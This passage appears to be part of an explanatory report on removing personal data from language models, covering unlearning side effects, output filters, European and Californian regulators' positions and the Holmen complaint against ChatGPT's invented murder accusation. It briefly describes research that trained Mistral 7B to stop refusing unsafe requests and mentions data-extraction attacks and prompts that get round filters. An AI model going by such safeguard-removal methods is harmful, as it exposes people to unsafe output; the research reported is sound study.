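Removals can also make a model less accurate about small groups. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 texts about people from one region and 20 about people from another. Removing ten from each takes away 1 per cent of the first group's texts and half of the second's. Shrishak therefore recommends checking a model's accuracy separately for each subgroup after unlearning.

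Shrishak also notes that some people are more likely than others to request deletion. Someone who follows technology news and has a lawyer will find the request form more easily than someone who has never heard of it. If requests come mostly from well-informed people, they get the benefit, even though the side effects can affect anyone.

### Changes in unrelated answers

Unlearning tends to do the most collateral damage to facts that resemble the removed ones. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses simple mathematical models in which this happens even though retraining would have preserved those facts. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measured the pattern in Llama 3.1 8B by using gradient ascent to remove sets of 50 Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on questions about the removed passages, by 3.6 points on other passages about the same subject, and by 2.9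 points on different subjects. For the invented physiotherapist's request, the most similar facts might be the addresses of other clinics in Bologna.

Su and colleagues could partly predict the damage from the texts before changing the model. A provider could use these predictions to decide which requests to handle with a filter instead.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's internal representations of apparently unrelated things can overlap, so removing one can affect answers about another. When the researchers deliberately chose removals that overlapped with other topics, scores for answers about those topics fell by an average of 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random removals of the same size lowered scores by only 0.052, which is probably closer to the effect of ordinary requests. Li and colleagues could repair much of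 the damage, but in some tests the repair also brought back part of what they had removed.

A provider may not notice such losses on a standard exam. Ko, Just and colleagues (*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, 2025) removed hazardous content from models, then searched for harmless questions the models could no longer answer. The altered models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to up to 98.7 per cent of the test questions, although the original model could answer them. The researchers had trained a second model to find such failures, so this figure is weak evidence of how often everyday questions would fail. Fixing the gaps also tended to create new ones.

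Training a model to refuse more or less often on one subject can also change how it responds on others. Refusal training can make it answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions, as described earlier. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, using NPO to stop Mistral 7B from refusing certain unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 96.5 to 39.5 per cent on prompts about bias and from 28 to 9.5 per cent on prompts about privacy, while its score on a general exam barely changed. Adding examples of proper refusals to the training brought the rates partway back, to 56.5 and 18 per cent. A provider might cause the same problem by training a model to stop refusing harmless questions about a requester's namesakes.

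All these experiments removed far more than one address, so a single request would probably have a much smaller effect, though thousands of requests together might not.

### What the public may lose

Some personal information should stay available. If a court really had convicted a physiotherapist of insurance fraud, her patients might want to know, and a chatbot that left it out could mislead them. An official could use the same form to hide a record of misconduct, and users would usually have no way to tell that anything was missing.

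Defenders of removal can reply that providers weigh each request, and that public roles and professional conduct count against removal. In one CNIL example, a public figure asks to be erased from a model that gives accurate information about the offices people hold, and the provider may in principle refuse. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, and the provider must in principle offer a solution. The refusal in the first example is also based on the high cost of retraining, so it doesn't settle what should happen when a cheap filter would be enough. Removal from a chatbot also leaves newspaper reports and court records in place, although people who rely on the chatbot may never look for them.

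A private company weighs removal requests out of public view. A requester who is refused can complain to a supervisory authority, but when the company grants a request, the people who lose the information, such as a doctor's patients, don't know about the decision and can't challenge it. Because unjustified removals rarely bring complaints, the company has a reason to remove too much. This is a serious concern when the information is about officials or professional misconduct, but it hardly applies to a private person's old address or a false claim of a conviction.

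### Safeguards and their costs

Releasing removals in batches makes it harder to tell who objected. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the AUC for detecting a deleted record fell from 0.972 when one record was deleted to 0.842 when 0.2 per cent of the data was deleted together. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, the number of texts removed together made little difference to how many an attacker could recover. Batching may therefore hide the requester better than the removed text. It also makes people wait, and the GDPR allows three months at most.

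Providers can also withhold probabilities. When Chen and colleagues' classifiers gave only the chosen category, comparing two versions worked little better than guessing. But a provider that publishes its weights can't withhold them. Withholding probabilities also deprives outside auditors of one of the best ways to check a removal.

*Differential privacy* limits how much any single example can change a model, usually by adding random noise during training. Shrishak describes combining it with a policy of retiring the model once enough requests arrive, instead of retraining for each one. The noise makes models less accurate. In Wu and colleagues' tests, when there was enough noise to remove most of the attacker's advantage from having both versions of the model, the model also lost most of its gains from fine-tuning.

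A provider could be more open about how it weighs requests by publishing how many came from private people, professionals and officials, and how many it granted in each group. The groups would have to be large, since an entry for one physiotherapist in Bologna would practically identify the invented Paola Ferri. Frequent reports would also allow another before-and-after comparison. If removals for health workers in Bologna rose from 40 to 41 in the month that the chatbot stopped discussing her, a reader could infer that her information had been removed on request. Yearly totals for broad groups would be safer, but they could not show whether any particular decision was fair. An independent auditor could check a sample of the full files in confidence, but that would reveal requesters' details to one more organisation.

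## Does suppressing an output satisfy data protection law?

Whether an output filter is enough depends largely on whether the model itself contains personal data. If it doesn't, the GDPR doesn't apply to the weights, and a provider that keeps the information out of answers may have done everything a requester can demand. If it does, the provider is still storing the requester's data behind the filter, and storage counts as processing under the GDPR. European authorities have given different answers to this question since 2023, and no court appears to have settled it.

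### Does a model contain personal data?

In guidance from October 2023, Denmark's data protection authority said it thought a model is not itself personal data. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is made from people's data but is not personal data if it contains only conclusions and totals.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), published by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues for the same view at greater length. A model splits text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments is information about anyone. In training, the model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", and that in other contexts "he" does, making *Mühe* ("effort"). On this view, the weights describe the German language rather than a woman called Mia Müller.

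In the second step, Hamburg's data protection authority compared tokens with IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which the EU Court of Justice has treated as personal data. Each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, but the authority found no such link in tokens or in the relationships between them.

Researchers have got models to repeat training data, which looks like a serious problem for this view. Hamburg's data protection authority replied that extracting the data usually takes a deliberate attack. Under the case law, information is personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. An attacker needs expertise, and needs the training data to check that the model did not make up the answer. One research team put the cost of an extraction attack at $200, but Hamburg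 objected that this covered only the 25 million queries, not the experts' time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. Bypassing a provider's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

If Hamburg's data protection authority was right, a company can keep a language model on its server without any duties under data protection law, even if the developer trained the model unlawfully. A requester would have no rights over the model itself, but could still demand access, correction or erasure for the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

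The argument about tokens would also wrongly imply that a printed address carries no information about anyone, because its separate letters carry none. In the invented case of Paola Ferri, the model gave her old street 20 times the probability after her name that it gave after scrambled versions of the name, which is hard to explain as a pattern of the Italian language. Her patient also got the address by asking an ordinary question, not by attacking the model.

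Hamburg's view fits the false fraud conviction better, because no page stated the conviction and it may not exist in a recognisable form until the model generates it.

### The European Board's case-by-case test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, rejected any general rule that models are anonymous. The Irish authority had asked for its view because the board's members had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters in mathematical form. Information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, which answers the point about tokens. The EDPB also counts inaccurate information that a model has inferred statistically as information that can relate to a person.

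A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining such data by asking it questions, "intentionally or not". Authorities have to consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data went into training. A model trained on text about a million people fails the test if it readily gives out one woman's address, even if it reveals nothing about the other 999,999.

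The EDPB says some models cannot be considered anonymous, including a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, and any model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training. A general-purpose chatbot is built for more than that, but users expect it to know who the prime minister is, so a regulator could argue that it comes close to the second example.

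A model that anyone can download needs to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can reach. The EDPB also wants authorities to consider direct access to the model. An output filter therefore can't make downloadable weights anonymous, because whoever downloads them need not run it. If people can reach the model only through the provider's service, a filter at least reduces the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries.

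The opinion sets out how to decide, without applying this to ChatGPT or any other named model. The EDPB also disagrees with Hamburg about unlawful training. Hamburg thought a developer's violations never affect a company that later uses the model. The EDPB takes that view only if the developer has made the model anonymous. Otherwise, the company should have checked where the training data came from and whether a court or authority had found an infringement.

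### Memorisation as a legal argument

Nolte, Finck and Meding go further than the EDPB in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that large language models are themselves personal data because they memorise training data. Legal duties would then apply from the collection of training text to the release of the model, and uploading its weights to a site such as Hugging Face could amount to publishing personal data. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), has also accepted that language models can reproduce personal information word for word.

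The experiments described earlier support the premise, but they also show that models memorise facts about some people and not others. A model can therefore fail the EDPB's test because of what it holds about other people, yet hold nothing about the requester. Showing that the model fails the test only gives her the right to ask, and the provider still has to find out whether the model holds her data.

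Hamburg's data protection authority may have changed its view. Pesch (2025) writes that, according to two independent sources, the authority expressly gave up its earlier view at a hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. This second-hand account of a statement in court is weaker evidence than a revised paper would be.

### California's shorter answer

California largely avoided the argument about storage. Assembly Bill 1008, signed in September 2024, amended the state's consumer privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it. Under this test, it doesn't matter whether an address is stored in the weights as text or as probabilities.

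The Hamburg paper dismayed Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill. She told Bloomberg Tax that it was "fascinating that anyone would contend" that models do not store private data (*Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*).

The amendment is of limited help. The Californian right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and the act excludes much publicly available information. Both limits might exclude an old address that a developer copied from a public web page. The act also protects only Californians, so the invented physiotherapist in Bologna could not rely on it.

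### What the French and British regulators accept

CNIL follows the EDPB in considering that language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data. People therefore have rights over the model as well as the training data. CNIL ranks retraining first because it erases or corrects data "at the heart of the model". If retraining is disproportionate, temporarily or permanently, a provider may use a robust filter instead.

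To decide what is proportionate, CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm its disclosure could do against the provider's freedom to run its business. It also considers the computing, staff and money that retraining would require, and the effect on the environment. This is why, in the two earlier examples, a provider may in principle refuse the public figure but must offer the insurance customer a solution.

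CNIL also recognises that a model's invented statements can do serious harm, for instance by wrongly presenting someone as a criminal or as dead. The false fraud conviction would therefore strongly support the hypothetical Paola Ferri's request. Her old address is less damaging, but a narrow filter takes little work, so the effort involved would be a poor reason for refusing that request too.

CNIL warns providers that they may later have to grant requests they can refuse now, if methods of unlearning or of identifying people in models improve. A provider that refused someone in 2026 because retraining cost too much would need to reconsider the request once a cheaper method worked. It would therefore have to keep a record of the people it refused, but CNIL does not say how often it should review their requests.

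The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which applies a British version of the GDPR, is more doubtful about filters. In *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, it notes that many respondents to its consultation recommended filters, but warns that they "may not be sufficient" because they leave the data in the model. Organisations need a way to handle requests about training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the model too. The ICO adds that without effective tools for this, their processing may be unlawful.

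In practice, the two regulators' positions may be closer than they sound. CNIL's condition that nobody can get round the filter is very strict. The ICO does not rule filters out, but it names no method that would be enough. It had asked for evidence of practical measures and received 28 responses from organisations, none of which gave clear and verifiable evidence of how developers could meet people's requests.

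Article 11 of the GDPR relieves organisations of some duties when they can't identify people, so a provider might argue that it can't tell whose data is in its model. The ICO and CNIL both require the provider to show that this is true and to let the requester send more information. The ICO adds that organisations should not treat Article 11 as a way out of their obligations. But CNIL accepts that a provider in this position need not keep its training data just so that it can retrain later. A company that lawfully deletes its training data may therefore have to do less for a requester than one that keeps it.

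### What the Irish authority has accepted

The Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for OpenAI, Google and Meta, so it matters most for many chatbots. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes how it handled a case involving an objection to training, and how the case ended. In October 2023, someone complained to the Dutch authority about OpenAI's response to a request for access to their data, and the complaint moved to the Irish regulator.

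OpenAI explained that its training data is unstructured and, unlike a search engine's data, has no index of people. It could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of the person. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. When the complainant also objected to training on their data, OpenAI promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

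The Commission asked the complainant to reply if they were dissatisfied. It heard nothing more, treated the complaint as settled and closed the file in May 2025. The outcome is weak evidence of what the law requires, because no one ruled on whether filtering future training runs was enough, and the complainant may have stayed silent out of either agreement or exhaustion.

The promise also did not apply to the existing model. Even in future models, its effect for someone like the invented Paola Ferri would depend on what counts as verified data. A filter that searched for her email address would miss a page that gave only her name and street.

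The Data Protection Commission's later report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), gives a broad account of its work on AI, including about two pages on the right to object. The report also covers supervision, in which companies voluntarily discuss new products with the Commission before launch. When it announced the report in September, the Commission (2026) counted about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. It listed improvements in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children, but none in removing people's information from finished models.

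The Data Protection Commission's latest statement, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, concerns AI agents that can read people's email and messages. It announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages, and reminded people that they can opt out of training. These measures protect people from future training, including some who never agreed to let an agent read their messages to a friend, but they do not deal with information already in a model.

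The *DPC statement on Meta AI*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, also focuses on training data. It describes monitoring the forms people can use to object to training on their public posts. So far, the Commission has written much more clearly about what goes into the next model than about what a provider must remove from the current one.

### The case for stopping at the output

Developers and industry groups told the ICO that retraining a model to erase someone's data was impractical or technically impossible. They wanted to handle erasure and correction in the application, mainly through output filters. The hypothetical provider with 500 requests a month would need 6,000 full training runs a year if it retrained for each one. If it handled requests in quarterly batches instead, it would meet the GDPR's longest deadline only if training took no time.

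They can also argue that personal information in a model does harm only when the model outputs it. If the chatbot never gives out the invented physiotherapist's old address, nobody will turn up at her old house because of it, even if the model's weights could still produce the address. The cost of retraining is certain, and retraining gives her little extra protection if the filter works.

The law on search engines gives this argument some support. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU Court of Justice decided that people could have certain results removed from searches for their names. The search engine could keep the pages in its index and show them in other searches. People now request this delisting under the GDPR's right to erasure. A filter that stops a chatbot from linking a name with a street looks rather similar to delisting.

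The comparison with search delisting has limits. A delisted page usually belongs to someone else, such as a newspaper with its own right to publish it. The provider made the model itself, and press freedom doesn't require a private person's old address to stay in the weights. Delisting is also easy to check, because the requester can search for her name and see whether the link has gone. A chatbot may withhold the information when she asks but reveal it to another user.

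Lokke Moerel, a privacy lawyer, argues that rights over training data protect people very little. *Do LLMs store personal data*, an IAPP article for privacy professionals, responds to Hamburg by calling storage the wrong question. Much of the technical evidence supports this view. Deleting one page leaves its copies elsewhere on the web, and no page states the false fraud conviction, so there is nothing to delete. Even with full rights over the training data, a requester could still find the chatbot repeating the accusation.

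That is a good reason to insist on rights over outputs, but not to give up the other rights. If the next training run includes the old address, the provider has to suppress it again. Once people can download a model and run it on their own computers, leaving the address out of the training data may be the only protection that still works.

### The case against stopping there

Civil society groups told the ICO that a developer that can't uphold people's rights is developing and deploying its model unlawfully, and must retrain it on data that complies with the law. They accepted that new technology may need new ways of meeting those rights, but rejected untested and unproven ones. They doubted that filters work, because users can often get round them with the right prompt.

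Their best point is that the developer created the difficulty by choosing to train on web pages about millions of people, knowing that it had no good way to take anyone out. If the difficulty of removal excused the developer, companies would gain by building systems that are as hard to correct as possible. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT took a similar position in May 2024, concluding, according to Bloomberg Tax, that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance".

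Taken to its limit, this argument would make almost every large language model trained on the open web unlawful in Europe, because they are all hard to correct. CNIL and the ICO have not drawn that conclusion, and CNIL treats cost as a legitimate factor to weigh. But if cost always outweighed the right to erasure, that right would have no effect on the largest models, which are the most expensive to retrain and have the most users.

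The GDPR's structure also counts against treating suppression as erasure. Article 18 gives people a right to *restriction*, separate from the right to erasure, which would be largely redundant if hiding data were the same as erasing it. Someone who disputes the accuracy of data can have its use restricted while the organisation checks, and someone who has objected can have it restricted while the organisation decides. The regulation's introductory text mentions making data unavailable to users as one way to do this, which is a fair description of an output filter.

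On this reading, a filter is a sound way to protect someone until the next retraining, but it is harder to defend as the final answer to a valid erasure request. A provider could reply that the filter is permanent, unlike most restrictions, and that no better method exists. That reply becomes weaker each time the provider trains a new model, because it could then leave the data out.

Cooper and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing information from a model and suppressing it in outputs are different goals, and that meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other.

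The appropriate remedy therefore depends on which right the requester is using. If the invented Paola Ferri requests erasure of her address, which the model memorised from a web page, she is asking for its removal, and suppression falls short of that even if it works perfectly. If she objects to the chatbot's false claim that she was convicted of a crime, she wants it to stop making that claim. There is no training record to remove, so suppression and further training are the only direct remedies, and the legal question is whether they work well enough. A regulator that demanded retraining in response to the false claim would impose a huge cost without ensuring that the chatbot stopped repeating it.

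### The Holmen complaint

A real complaint tests these arguments on a much worse accusation. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role who has never been accused of any crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. The chatbot replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also said he had tried to kill a third son and was serving 21 years in prison.

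As noyb's *Complaint* (2025) points out, the answer correctly said that Holmen has three sons and comes from Trondheim, and the age gap it gave between two of the boys was close to the real one. Some of this could be luck, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and three children are all boys about one time in eight, but getting all these details right by chance is much less likely. The model may have combined real information about his family with an invented crime, so one answer might need both removal and suppression.

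Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025, noyb complained on his behalf to the Norwegian authority. It argued that OpenAI had broken Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also asked the authority to restrict the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

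By then, OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and this version no longer called Holmen a murderer. An OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an earlier version and that online search had since improved accuracy.

The industry argues that suppressing the output largely solves the problem, because the harm came from the output and the output has stopped. This argument deserves some weight, since Holmen was most afraid that someone would read the story and believe it, and a person who asks ChatGPT about him is now much less likely to see it.

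But noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the false data "may still remain" in the system. ChatGPT uses conversations for training by default, so his own chat might have fed the story back into it. According to noyb, he could be sure the data was gone only if the entire model were retrained, and the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as much as to data it shows to users. Noyb had made much the same objection to blocking in its earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth.

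The claim that something remains in the model is plausible but unproven. Web search gives the model better material but does not change its weights, so the old story might return in a product without search, or when the search finds nothing useful. An obvious first test would be to ask the same question with search switched off, but noyb's complaint does not report one. If the story did not appear, that alone would not prove much, because of the limits of small numbers of prompts discussed earlier. A regulator could ask OpenAI for the probability that the older model assigns to the accusation after Holmen's name.

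noyb's two positions also fit together awkwardly. It believes that only full retraining would give certainty, but asks for fine-tuning, which may merely suppress the story. And retraining would give less certainty than noyb suggests, because the model probably made the murders up in the first place. Fine-tuning is a reasonable request if the aim is accurate answers, and a weak one if the aim is to prove that nothing is left.

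noyb had tried to keep the case in Norway. It complained against OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office mainly handled sales. It found only 22 employees there on LinkedIn and accused the Irish authority of "protection by inaction". The case went to Ireland anyway. In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending before the Irish authority, with no new entry since 30 June 2025. The Garante's questions about false statements, which the annulled Italian fine never covered, went to the same authority.

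### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may answer part of the question by changing the law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the regulation think tank CERRE, describes the package as both a legal and an economic intervention. The part that amends the AI Act has been in force since 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). The part that would amend the GDPR was still a proposal in early December 2026.

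A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. EAIF (2026) considers the change overdue and says legal uncertainty has led European companies to train models outside the EU. It argues that the article would not create an exception for AI, because companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, and people could still object.

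The Commission's wording includes an "unconditional right to object", which would make objecting easier than under Article 21. Someone who wanted an old address left out of OpenAI's training data would not have to explain why, and the company could not weigh their reasons against its own interests. They would still have to know that the company was using their data, and the company would still have to find it.

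The same article would require safeguards against the disclosure of personal data that remains in a model after training. This implies that some data can remain, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's 2024 view.

A second change concerns the GDPR's special categories of data, such as information about someone's health, religion or sexual orientation. Under the Commission's proposal, AI developers would first have to take measures to avoid collecting such data. If they still found some in their training data or in the model, they would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to effectively protect the data from being used to produce outputs or from reaching other people.

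The third step would write output suppression into the GDPR as a fallback. That would significantly strengthen the industry's argument, although the order of the steps still treats removal as the better remedy. Cost would also become a problem again. Developers could skip removal almost every time if "disproportionate effort" were judged by the cost of retraining a large model, but they would have much less excuse if it were judged by the extra cost of leaving the data out of a training run that would happen anyway.

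The fallback would not directly cover either of the invented physiotherapist's requests, because an old address is ordinary personal data and the GDPR deals with criminal convictions in a separate article. A provider would no doubt argue that if suppression is enough for a medical diagnosis, it is also enough for an address. The physiotherapist could answer that the fallback is an exception for data the developer tried to avoid collecting, and that nobody tried to avoid collecting her address.

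The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, has its own text, dated 21 October 2026. The Council and the European Parliament must agree on the same wording before the GDPR can change, so the Commission's version may be amended. If they dropped the word "unconditional", for instance, a requester might still have to explain her situation. Until new rules take effect, providers must answer objections under the existing Articles 16, 17 and 21.
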